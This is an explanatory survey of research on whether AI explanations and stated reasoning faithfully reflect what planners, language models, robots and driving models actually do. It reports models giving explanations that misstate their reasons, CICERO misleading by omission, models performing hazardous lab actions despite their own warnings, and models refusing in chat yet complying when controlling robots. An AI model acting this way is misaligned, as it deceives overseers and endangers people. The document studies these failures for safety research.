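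Even a correct causal link explains only what an action contributes to the plan. Taking Ring Road gets the van to the hospital, but so would River Road, which the finished plan does not mention. To answer the driver, a program can change the planning problem to fit the question and solve it again. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a tool that does this and compares the two plans. Forcing the van's planner to use River Road would produce a plan with a cost of 19 instead of 15. This comparison doesn't rely on a language model's guesses, although the driver may still want a language model to put it into words. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users clearly preferred language-model interfaces for such explanations to a baseline interface, but showed only a trend toward reaching an acceptable plan in fewer steps.

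### CICERO: descriptions that change the next plan

Text that describes a choice can also influence later choices. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced CICERO, Meta's agent for a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, without binding promises, and then move at the same time. In 40 online games against people, CICERO's average score was more than double that of its opponents.

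A planner chooses CICERO's moves, and a language model writes its messages. Before each message, the planner supplies an *intent*, made up of the move CICERO currently plans and a move it would like the other player to make. The language model learned to write messages that fit these intents, so for CICERO's own move, the message describes a choice already made. Changing the intent changes the message, even on the same board. An intent to move an army to Belgium, for example, leads to a request for support there.

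The replies, in contrast, are upstream text. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which CICERO, playing France, has offered England a truce. When England agrees, CICERO withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. When England answers with hostility, CICERO attacks. When England makes a suspiciously one-sided proposal, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast. The board is the same in all three cases, so CICERO's moves differ because of England's reply.

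CICERO's own messages feed into its planner too, because they are part of the conversation. The planner picks the move *a* that maximizes

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is the move's expected value given what the other players will probably do, and τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would play *a* after the same conversation. The weight λ is only 0.003. Suppose that CICERO has promised to support an ally, and that a person would then give the support with probability 0.90 and attack the ally with probability 0.01. The conversation favors the support by 0.003 × log(0.90/0.01), or about 0.0135. If the expected value of the attack is higher by more than that, CICERO attacks.

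An honest message from CICERO can become false because CICERO recomputes its intent after every message it sends or receives, and plays the latest one at the end of the turn. For example, it may tell Germany about a move it plans to make, then change the plan after hearing from Russia. A player who compares the message with the move will think CICERO lied, although the message was accurate when CICERO sent it.

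Bakhtin and colleagues' measurements support a narrower claim than their description of CICERO's dialogue as "largely honest". Experts examined unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found that 93% were consistent with CICERO's plan at the time, compared with 83% when the language model did not receive the intent. One filter removed messages that contradicted the intent, but in a test it caught only 65% of those it should have caught, and CICERO still sometimes contradicted its plans. The ratings compare messages with CICERO's plans at the time, not with the moves it eventually played.

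Another filter removed messages that would hurt CICERO's own prospects, such as one that told a player which of their territories CICERO was about to attack. CICERO could therefore mislead by omission even if every message it sent was true.

CICERO's statements about later turns had a weaker basis than those about the current turn, which was the only one the planner considered. A model that imitates human players supplied the intended moves for future turns, so a promise to help next year was a prediction of what a person might do rather than a report of the planner's decision. The reasons CICERO gave also had a weaker basis, because intents contained moves but no explanations for them. If CICERO told an ally that it was moving a fleet to guard against Italy, the planner had supplied the move, but the language model had generated the reason.

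## What faithfulness means for text that directs and text that describes

CICERO's explanation of a fleet move could describe the move correctly but give the wrong reason for it, and still sound convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. A text generator trained on human explanations, like the one Kim and colleagues built for driving, tends to produce plausible explanations, but its training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misstates the model's reasoning.

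They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. This is fair for large neural networks but too strong for a planner with a readable record. Anyone who can add up the delivery van's costs can check that the school penalty kept the van off River Road.

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) draws a related distinction about people. Someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not do it for that reason. In one example, a driver approaching a turn has a reason to raise an arm, because a signal is due and the driver knows how to give one, but might instead raise it to wave to a friend. Davidson argues that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has described this causal view as dominant, although some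 philosophers hold that reasons explain an action by making it intelligible from the agent's point of view.

The distinction between a good reason for an action and the reason that caused it applies even to a robot without beliefs or wishes. A closed drawer is a good reason to fetch the sponge instead of the towel, but something else may have caused the robot's choice. Davidson requires the reason to have caused the action, but the sentence reporting it need not have played any part. A driver who later says "I was signaling" gives the true reason if the intention to signal caused the driver to raise an arm, even though the remark came too late to affect the action.

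### Two standards

The purpose of an instruction is to get something done, so the standard for upstream text concerns what the robot does with it. Consider three kitchen robots that fall short:

- One fetches the towel when the text names the sponge, and the sponge when the text names the towel. It has content sensitivity but no follow-through.
- Another fetches the sponge for every spill, and its language model nearly always writes "sponge". Its follow-through is high, but it has no content sensitivity.
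- Another obeys the text in most scenes, but fetches the sponge whenever the camera shows a large puddle, whatever the text says. Its average scores look good, but in those scenes a bypass path decides.

Faithful upstream text therefore needs content sensitivity, follow-through and no decisive bypass path, which is a route around the text that decides what the text is supposed to decide. A camera that only guides the arm past the glasses is not a decisive bypass. An instruction such as "fetch the sponge" can meet this standard without giving a reason.

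A description is meant to inform, so narration is judged by report accuracy. The text has to give the planner's actual choice and the factors that determined it, and let a reader predict what the planner would do if those factors changed. The narrated robot's caption about the spill gives the right choice and a real factor, but it omits the closed drawer. If somebody leaves the drawer open tomorrow, the planner will pick the towel, but a reader of the caption will expect the sponge again.

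Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this kind, in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. They warn against substituting a measure of whether explanations help users with their own task. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The explanations look more convincing when the model is right, so users do better with this system, even though none of the explanations reflects the model's reasoning.

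The predictions have to cover changed situations, because different reasons can produce the same choice. The delivery van took Ring Road one day because of the school penalty and another day because of the drawbridge. Removing the school from the map would change its route only on the first day.

### Checking a description against behavior

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how well a model meets part of this standard. For each factor in a question, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when another language model edits that factor, and how often the model's explanations imply that the factor mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two.

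In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to pick the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job. It picked the woman in 74% of trials. After the experimenters swapped the applicants' genders, it picked the other applicant, who was now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

In a simplified version of the kitchen example, suppose the spill and the closed drawer each affect the planner's choice (an effect of 1), while the towel's color and the time of day do not (an effect of 0). A caption that mentions only the spill has a correlation of 0.58 with these effects, and one that mentions both the spill and the drawer has a correlation of 1. A caption that mentioned both but got the drawer's role backward would also score 1, so the prediction test is still needed even when the score is high. The score can be used for narration because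 it does not depend on whether the explanation influenced the answer.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* treats a model's description of its own decisions as a commitment that later decisions can break. The model produces a causal graph, a diagram of which factors should affect a type of decision and which should not. The auditors then give it fresh prompts without the graph, change factors that the graph implies are irrelevant, and check whether the decisions stay the same. They also check whether the model uses information available only after the outcome. In tasks about admissions and loan defaults, the models' decisions often violated their own graphs, and random variation in the output did not fully explain the violations. In the kitchen, an auditor could have the robot state that the towel's color never matters, then replace the white towel with a red one and check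 whether the robot's decision changes.

### The same sentence on four robots

Suppose four kitchen robots display the same sentence: "I am fetching the sponge because the towel's drawer is closed." In every kitchen, the drawer is closed and the robot fetches the sponge. Two of the robots are instructed robots with obedient controllers, and the other two are narrated robots.

| Case | What settled the choice | Someone changes "sponge" to "towel" in the text | Someone opens the drawer and the robot chooses again |
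|---|---|---|---|
| Directing and accurate | The language model avoids closed drawers | The arm goes for the towel | The robot fetches the towel |
| Directing but wrong about the reason | The language model picks the object that its prompt lists first | The arm goes for the towel | The robot fetches the sponge |
| Describing and accurate | The planner counts the effort of opening the drawer | The arm goes for the sponge | The robot fetches the towel |
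| Describing and inaccurate | The planner has a penalty for soiling clean towels | The arm goes for the sponge | The robot fetches the sponge |

We can test whether the text directs the robot by editing it, but to check whether the stated reason is true, we have to open the drawer. When the order of the prompt determines the choice, the "because" clause is false even though the controller carries out the command perfectly. A log of successful deliveries would not reveal the error, because the controller needs only the name of the object. The accurate narrator's sentence changes only what the tablet shows, but a user can rely on it to predict how an open drawer would affect the robot's choice.

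Language models respond to irrelevant features such as the order of a list. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which the correct option was always in the same position in a multiple-choice prompt's examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the position in their explanations.

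Real robots will rarely fit one row of the table exactly. Explanations simplify, so most will mislead in some situation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input.

### Does faithful text have to cause the action?

Many researchers would not call the accurate narrator faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for example, classifies reasoning as unfaithful if the model constructed it to justify a predetermined answer. The argument behind such definitions can be set out in four steps:

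1. A text is faithful only if it reflects the process that produced the action.
2. Text that did not help to produce the action was not part of that process.
3. Text that was not part of the process does not reflect it.
4. Therefore, text that did not help to produce the action is not faithful.

The premise that text from outside the process cannot reflect it is weak. A flight recorder takes no part in flying the plane, but its record can be accurate. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the more careful claim that there is no strong reason to believe post-hoc reasoning is faithful, because it does not change the model's answer. This applies to a situation-only narrator. There is more reason to trust a record-based narrator, even though its text changes nothing either.

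The blogger nostalgebraist raised a broader objection in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Experimenters had often tested whether the answer of a language model that reasons in writing first depended on the written reasoning alone. According to nostalgebraist, this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. It is not necessary because the text and the answer can have a common cause, so the text can be an accurate transcript without affecting the answer. It is not sufficient because reasoning that openly argues for answer A on the basis of B could also contain a coded argument for A on the basis of C, and the model could answer A because of C.

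Davidson's causal view of reasons faces a similar difficulty. The philosopher Bill Brewer discusses an exhausted climber who desperately wants to be rid of the weight of her partner on a rope. She realizes that letting go would achieve this, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief caused his fall, but she did not drop him for that reason. Similarly, a sentence about a drawer could cause a robot to fetch the sponge merely because the sentence was long.

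Nostalgebraist also doubts that the answer should always depend on the text. Imagine that a machine takes over a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and switches off just before they name the main language of Paris. An honest person would say "French", but this would count as unfaithful in the experiment. By the same reasoning, a controller that ignored a corrupted instruction to put a knife in a toy box would be behaving well.

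The objection is right about what makes an explanation true, but causal dependence still matters to anyone who wants to intervene. A user who types "towel" or a filter that deletes "knife" can change the action only if the action depends on the text. Editing a transcript of a decision made elsewhere doesn't change that decision, even if the transcript is accurate. A controller that can override a corrupted instruction may also override a correction.

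Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is faithful only if its steps affect the answer and the text discloses every critical factor. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it correctly. They accept that reasoning can influence the answer and still be unfaithful because it omits other influences. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise treats causing the answer and disclosing what matters as separate properties.

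The causal requirement makes sense for text that a model presents as its reasoning, because such text implies that the answer came from it. The narrated robot's caption implies only that the planner chose the sponge for a certain reason, which can be true whether or not the caption moved the arm.

Researchers also disagree about how much a faithful text may omit. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to a common test that labels reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. They regard such reasoning as incomplete, which is unavoidable when a model compresses a large computation into a few sentences. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. For narration, how much a text may omit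 depends partly on its purpose. A caption can leave out the towel's color, but it must mention the drawer if the drawer decided the choice.

### What an overseer can infer

An overseer, a person or program that watches the robot and can step in, can do the most when the text directs the robot and gives true reasons. The overseer can then edit or veto the next action and predict what the robot will do when the kitchen changes. If the text directs the robot but gives false reasons, the overseer can still edit or veto the next action but can't rely on those reasons to predict later choices.

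An accurate description also lets an overseer make predictions, but an overseer who dislikes the choice has to adjust the planner's costs or press the stop button. An inaccurate description can be worse than none. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the car's text reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the text would investigate why the system missed the cyclist, when the fault was in the classification.

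Text can also be useful as a warning without fully meeting either standard. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggest that written reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if some of the relevant information is missing.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) pairs harmless-sounding instructions with hazards in the scene, and compares six models' answers in chat with their behavior when they control a robot step by step. In 55% of the step-by-step episodes that ended in a hazardous action, the model had flagged the hazard beforehand. In 32%, it had not mentioned the hazard. The share with a warning was 73% when Alt included chat answers and written plans, which did not move the robot. A program that read the text before each command could have caught many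 of the hazardous actions, but it might also have stopped robots that mentioned a hazard and then acted safely.

The models acted despite their own warnings. In the simulator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid would generate chlorine gas, planned to mention this in its final report, and then poured the bleach into the acid. Its warning was true and came before the action, but an overseer who read it as a decision to stop would have been wrong.

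### Does a refusal stop the robot?

Whether a refusal stops the robot depends on how the text connects to the controller. If the controller does nothing without a command, a refusal leaves it with nothing to carry out. *RationalVLA* (2025) tests designs in which a vision-language model rejects defective instructions before the movement policy acts on them. On the narrated robot, the arm would move anyway, and "I will not fetch the knife" would be a false description. A learned controller may also act without a command, as OpenVLA-OFT did when it was given an empty instruction and completed the scene's usual task.

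Many newer systems let the language model issue robot commands directly, and speech to the user may be one of those commands. A refusal and the next command are then separate outputs, and the robot stays still only if the model issues no more movement commands. In one of Alt's tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash discovered that an item was a *Salmonella* culture and declined to put it in a refrigerator for reagents. The operator replied that the refrigerator would be fine until the morning, and the model put the culture in. It gave way in nine of its ten episodes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never gave way in 1,131 episodes with this kind of pressure, so how reliably a refusal predicts the robot's behavior depends on the model. Alt suggests monitoring the commands as well, for example by checking each pour against the laboratory's records.

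A refusal in chat is weak evidence about what the same model will do with a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven models on dangerous tasks such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on a physical robot.

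*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with software tools in five smaller or older models. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in a matching run with tools. In both studies, the refusal and the action came from separate runs. The studies therefore show that a model's behavior can change with the interface, but they don't show that a robot carried out an action while its model was refusing it.

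Alt's results are more mixed. The three open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks, took hazardous actions far more often when controlling a robot, but the three closed models showed no measurable increase. Both robot studies included GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why their results differ. The studies used different hazards, and Sun and colleagues counted refusals while Alt counted hazardous actions.

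*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model's words and actions separately. A reply counts as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or forbidden. A reply that the necessary tool is unavailable does not count, because the model might proceed once it has the tool. The experimenters inspect the tool calls to see what the model did.

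Refusing in the middle of a task is also difficult because the robot may already be holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tested this by letting an ordinary policy begin a prohibited task and then transferring control to a policy trained not to do it. The new policy did not reliably stop. Some policies left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding, so a robot that refuses partway through also needs a safe action, such as setting the bottle down.

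## Tests of whether driving models act on their stated reasons

Some driving models write their reasons before they output a trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. These models are convenient to test because an experimenter can change the words and measure in meters how far the trajectory moves, or train a second model that writes no reasons and compare the driving. Two research groups have run such tests in detail, one mostly by retraining models and the other by editing their text.

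### Training with parts left out

For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 training examples based on recordings of real drives. Each example contains camera images, a short description of the vehicle's state, a passage of reasoning, and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. The description gives the car's current velocity, its positions and speeds over the past three seconds, and the next point on its route. The reasoning covers lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, and ends with a driving decision.

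GPT-4.1 wrote the training reasoning from a prompt that included the driver's future path and an instruction to sound as if it were predicting. The reasoning is therefore a post-hoc account of a person's driving. A model that learns to write such text before its trajectory could still come to depend on it, because the training text contains hints about the path.

Song and colleagues trained several versions of one vision-language model, each with different parts of the data. They tested the versions on 14 types of traffic situation, with 200 scenarios of each type. The open-loop score, which runs from 0 to 100, compares the planned path with the human driver's path without moving a car. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points of the two paths. At three seconds, the results were:

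| Version | Open-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and vehicle-state text | 92.56 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning and images, but no record of past motion | 82.82 | 0.78 m |
| Reasoning and images, but no vehicle-state text | 54.56 | 2.26 m |

The version without images matched the others. It also did as well in a closed-loop test, where a simulated car carries out the plans (92.54, against 92.38 for the full version), and in the situations that Song and colleagues classed as hard, such as starting a left turn. A car's recent motion evidently predicts most of what it will do in the next three seconds, at least well enough to achieve these scores.

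Each row of the table is a separately trained network, so the scores show that a model can do without the text, but not that the written reasoning had no effect on the full version's driving. The same limit applies to the results from robot arms trained without instructions.

The low score in the last row does not show that the model failed to use its reasoning either. The images all come from a single moment, so the model cannot work out the car's speed from them, however well it reasons. Testing the same model with neither reasoning nor vehicle-state text would show whether reasoning helps when the shortcut is gone. The closest case in the study is a different network, OmniDrive, which trained on separate tasks such as detection and planning, without reasoning that led up to the plan. It scored 57.32 without vehicle-state text, slightly better than the 54.56 of the model that reasoned,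 but the networks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reasoning.

Song and colleagues also checked whether the result came from teaching reasoning and planning together. They first trained a model only to write reasoning, then trained a planner on the reasoning that model generated. The planner scored 91.64 with text describing the vehicle's state and 49.61 without it, so it still relied heavily on the car's recorded motion.

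### False speeds and reversed histories

Two further tests use false vehicle-state text without changing the trained model. In the first, Song and colleagues added a small sideways component to the car's stated velocity. For a car traveling at 10 meters per second, for example, a false leftward speed of 1 meter per second would carry it 3 meters sideways over three seconds. With additions of this proportion, 10% of the car's speed, the planned endpoint moved on average 2.17 times as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car, with a mean shift of 5.89 meters.

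Song and colleagues argue that a model reasoning from the scene would have corrected the false speed. This criticism is partly unfair, because it is reasonable for a model to rely on the text when it has no other access to its own speed. But the model also moved twice as far as the false speed implies, which is harder to justify. In one stopping scenario, the model correctly reasoned that the car should wait at a red light with pedestrians present, but its trajectory swerved sideways.

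In another experiment, the team rewarded the model during training for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered to the drive. The model learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the same false speed still shifted its endpoint by 5.77 meters.

The second test mirrors the sideways part of the car's past motion but leaves its current state unchanged, so a car that had been drifting left appears to have been drifting right. In one example, the road curved left and the original plan ended 3.62 meters to the left. With the mirrored history, the reasoning still called for steering more sharply left, but the plan ended 1.37 meters to the right. Song and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and found this contradiction in every sample they tested.

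This is their best evidence that the text does not direct the planner. The history reached the trajectory through a path that bypassed the reasoning, and when the history and the reasoning disagreed, that path determined the direction. The test does not measure how much the reasoning contributes when the two agree, because the reasoning stayed nearly the same throughout. Measuring that contribution requires changing the reasoning.

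### What a planning score can hide

In the current version of the study, Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with a contradictory one. The open-loop score was 92.39, almost the same as the 92.56 for the model's own reasoning. If the trajectory followed the decision, a contradictory decision should have made it much worse.

However, the score is too coarse to settle the matter because it is based on pass/fail thresholds. At the three-second horizon, a plan counts as a miss only if some point lies more than 6 meters from the human driver's path, and a scenario fails only if more than 30% of its plans are misses. Average and final distances of up to 8 meters pass, as do heading errors of up to 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. If the original plan matched the human driver exactly and the contradictory decision moved the car one full lane to the left, about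 3.7 meters, the new plan would still pass all these tests and keep its score of 100.

A nearly unchanged score therefore does not prove a nearly unchanged path. The experimenter should compare the edited trajectory with the unedited one directly. (The comparison between separately trained versions suffers less from this problem, because their average distances from the human path also agree to within a centimeter.)

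Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention weights while it wrote its trajectory. The final layer gave 27% of its attention to the vehicle-state text, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. They read this as a sign that planning and reasoning are almost entirely disconnected. But 19% is not a small share, and the middle layers gave more attention to the reasoning (21%) than to the vehicle-state text (18%).

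Attention weights do not prove that a network depends on a word, or that it doesn't. A network can attend to a word without using it, or, like the robot controller π0.5, use information that has already moved from the word into the image features.

### Editing the reasoning of released models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far the trajectory itself moved. They ran the released versions of four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, and two generations of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. They say that Song and colleagues did not edit the reasoning of a fixed model. That fits the main experiments in an earlier version of the DriveMind study, but the current version reports swapping the decision.

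The four models differ in how reasoning reaches the trajectory. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, Alpamayo-R1, the older Alpamayo model, takes in two seconds of video from four cameras, text commands and the car's recent motion, and outputs reasoning and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. Alpamayo-1.5 came out in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), it has a new underlying vision-language model and further training by reinforcement learning.

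Manalu and colleagues used five kinds of edit:

- *Deletion* removes the reasoning.
- *Filler* puts meaningless text in its place.
- *Swap* substitutes different driving content.
- *Mistake* rewrites the decision, so that the text tells the car to go the opposite way.
- *Negation* reverses what the text asserts.

The first two test whether the model needs some reasoning to be there. The other three test whether it matters what the reasoning says.

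For each scene, the software saves the model's own reasoning and trajectory. It then feeds that reasoning back in unchanged to check that insertion works. Using the same random seed, it then inserts a paraphrase and an edited text. The effect of an edit is how much more it moves the trajectory than the paraphrase does, so a negative value means the paraphrase moved it more.

For scale, the experimenters also blanked each model's camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, the mistake edit moved the path 0.639 meters more than a paraphrase did, which is about 19% of the 3.28 meters it moved when the cameras were blanked. The ADE here compares two trajectories from the same model, so a larger value means more movement, not necessarily worse driving.

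| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
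| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

All values are in meters. The DriveLM set has 799 scenes and the PhysicalAI-AV set has 349 real driving events.

AutoVLA and ORION reacted mostly to missing or meaningless text. Text directing ORION the opposite way changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain it. In the terms used for the kitchen robots, these models were responsive but had little content sensitivity. AutoVLA's reaction to the mistake edit was still 8% of the camera effect on one dataset and 10% on the other.

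Alpamayo-1.5 behaved almost in the opposite way. Deleting its reasoning had nearly no effect, but all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a meter or more. A deletion test alone would therefore have missed the text's influence. The camera images and the text are probably each enough to produce the usual path. Alpamayo-R1 fell in between, responding clearly to the mistake edit and only slightly to swap and negation.

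These results suggest that Song and colleagues go too far in concluding that current training methods in general leave planning disconnected from reasoning. Their conclusion fits the models they trained and may fit AutoVLA and ORION, but it doesn't fit Alpamayo-1.5.

### Is 19% a lot?

Manalu and colleagues describe the effects of the text as small relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking is a severe comparison, however, because it removes every lane marking, car and pedestrian at once and gives the model an input unlike anything in normal driving. Part of the 3.28-meter shift may come from the strangeness of the blank images rather than from the loss of information. This is more plausible because Song and colleagues' blind version shows that a model can learn to plan a short path without images.

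The effect on Alpamayo-1.5 looks larger when compared with the width of a lane. The mistake edit moved the endpoint of its path 2.09 meters more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. The average also doesn't show how the movement was distributed across scenes. A mean ADE of 0.639 meters could come from a slight shift in every scene, or from a shift of more than 6 meters in one scene out of ten and none in the rest. The second pattern would mean that the text sometimes controls the path.

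The effect is better judged against the distance between the paths a model produces when it plans to go left and when it plans to go right. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of AutoVLA's paths after "left" and after "right" were 7.06 meters apart. Telling it to go the opposite way moved the endpoint only 0.39 meters more than the paraphrase did. Many of the 799 scenes involve no left or right decision, which lowers the average. But even if the whole effect came from the 202 scenes in which AutoVLA stated a side, it would average about 1.6 meters in those scenes, less than a quarter of the distance between left and right. By this measure too, AutoVLA's words had little effect on its direction.

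The percentages are also a poor way to compare models. A model that hardly used its cameras would have a small camera effect, so even a weak response to text would look large by comparison.

### Removing an object from the scene

A model may treat edited reasoning differently from its own. Another experiment avoids this problem by changing the scene and letting the model write new reasoning. Manalu and colleagues chose objects that a model had named in its reasoning, removed them from the camera images with photo-editing software, and ran AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models again.

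When objects were removed from the images, the new reasoning no longer mentioned them, so it reflected what was in the images. The trajectories did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

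The model wrote both passages itself, so tampering with the text cannot explain the mismatch. The experiment shows that a model can update its reasons without carrying them out, but not how often it does so. However, a nudge within a lane may be only half a meter, so a switch from right to left can be hard to see in a plotted path. The changed image may also have pushed the path one way while the changed text pushed it the other.

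### Following the text without responding to it

In their last test, Manalu and colleagues took the unedited scenes in which a model's own reasoning committed it to the left or the right, and checked whether the trajectory ended on that side of the starting direction. The follow-through rate is the share of these scenes in which it did. The table shows this rate next to the effect of the mistake edit, which is given as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION was left out because its reasoning named a side too rarely.

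| Model and dataset | Effect of reversing the decision | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

Of the models tested, AutoVLA's text predicted its path best, but its path also changed least when the text was changed. A common cause would explain both results. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with the images, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. In that case, a passenger could rely on the text to learn which way the car was about to go, but could not redirect the car by editing the text. The match between text and path also doesn't show whether AutoVLA's stated reasons for turning are true.

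Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state a theorem that if a model computes its action only through its reasoning, each step of the reasoning and the final action must be consistent with what came before. A model can also be consistent without computing its action this way, so consistency checks can expose some unfaithful text but cannot prove that the text directed the car.

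The Alpamayo-1.5 result is stranger because the model's path responds to the meaning of its text, yet the stated side matches the endpoint no more often than chance. It matched in 71 of 155 cases, and chance would give about 78, give or take 6. The half-meter movement in response to edits is compatible with this if the text mainly changes the car's speed, or if it shifts the path slightly without determining the side on which it ends. The endpoint may also be a poor measure of whether the car did what the text said.

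### Could the bend of the road explain it?

The test reads the direction from the sideways position of the endpoint, relative to the way the car faced at the start. On a curved road, a car that simply stays in its lane ends up to one side. If it has traveled a distance *s* along a bend of radius *R*, the sideways shift is roughly

*s*² / (2*R*).

A gentle bend in the road can make the test count a contradiction even when the car moves as the reasoning describes. At 10 meters per second, a car covers 64 meters in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometer, which a driver would hardly notice, it ends up about 2 meters to the side. At 20 meters per second, the shift is about 8 meters. If the reasoning describes a nudge to the right around some barricades, and the car moves half a meter right within its lane while the road bends this gently to the left, the endpoint is still well to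 the left. At the lower speed, a bend with a radius of 4 kilometers is enough to cancel the nudge.

If left and right bends are equally common and usually have a larger effect than the nudges, a car that carried out every nudge would still score close to 50%. Both Alpamayo models score about that. The study's examples of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning involve such nudges, so this explanation is worth taking seriously.

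Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 meters apart at the median. This looks more damaging because random bends should cancel out over many scenes and leave the nudges visible, but 155 scenes may be too few for that. If the road typically makes the endpoints vary by 5 meters, the difference between two medians of this sample size is uncertain by about 1 meter. Nudges of half a meter in each direction would produce a true difference of 1 meter, which could easily go undetected.

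AutoVLA reached 89% on the same dataset, with the same roads, but it stated a side in only 74 scenes, less than half as many as Alpamayo-1.5. Those scenes may have been mainly proper turns, where the car moves many meters sideways and a gentle bend makes no difference. If so, part of the gap between 89% and 46% comes from comparing turns with nudges, which makes the gap weaker evidence against the explanation.

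None of this shows that Alpamayo-1.5 followed its text, because a model that ignored the stated side would also score around 50%. Measuring the endpoint relative to the lane's center would separate the two explanations. So would comparing the paths after "left" and "right" in the same scene, since the bend is the same for both. The mistake edit already produces such pairs, but the published distances measure only how far the path moved, not whether it moved toward the side that the new text named.

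### Conflicting results for the same model

*CausalDriveBench* also put contradictory reasons into Alpamayo-1.5 but, in conflict with the results of the other edits, found nearly identical trajectories and no measurable influence of the text. The scenes may explain some of the difference, since *CausalDriveBench* uses nuScenes, a dataset of city drives, while the PhysicalAI-AV recordings come in the Alpamayo models' native input format. Small differences in how the text enters the model could also matter. Until somebody runs both sets of edits on the same scenes, the evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the content of its reasons comes from only one study.

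The main experiment in *CausalDriveBench* tests 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. For some questions, the driving models also had to produce the path the car would have taken. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered better did not produce better paths. Most paths either changed too much in response to the imagined change or stayed as they were in the real scene. With so few models, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence, and a model's answers to test questions may not match the reasoning it writes while driving.

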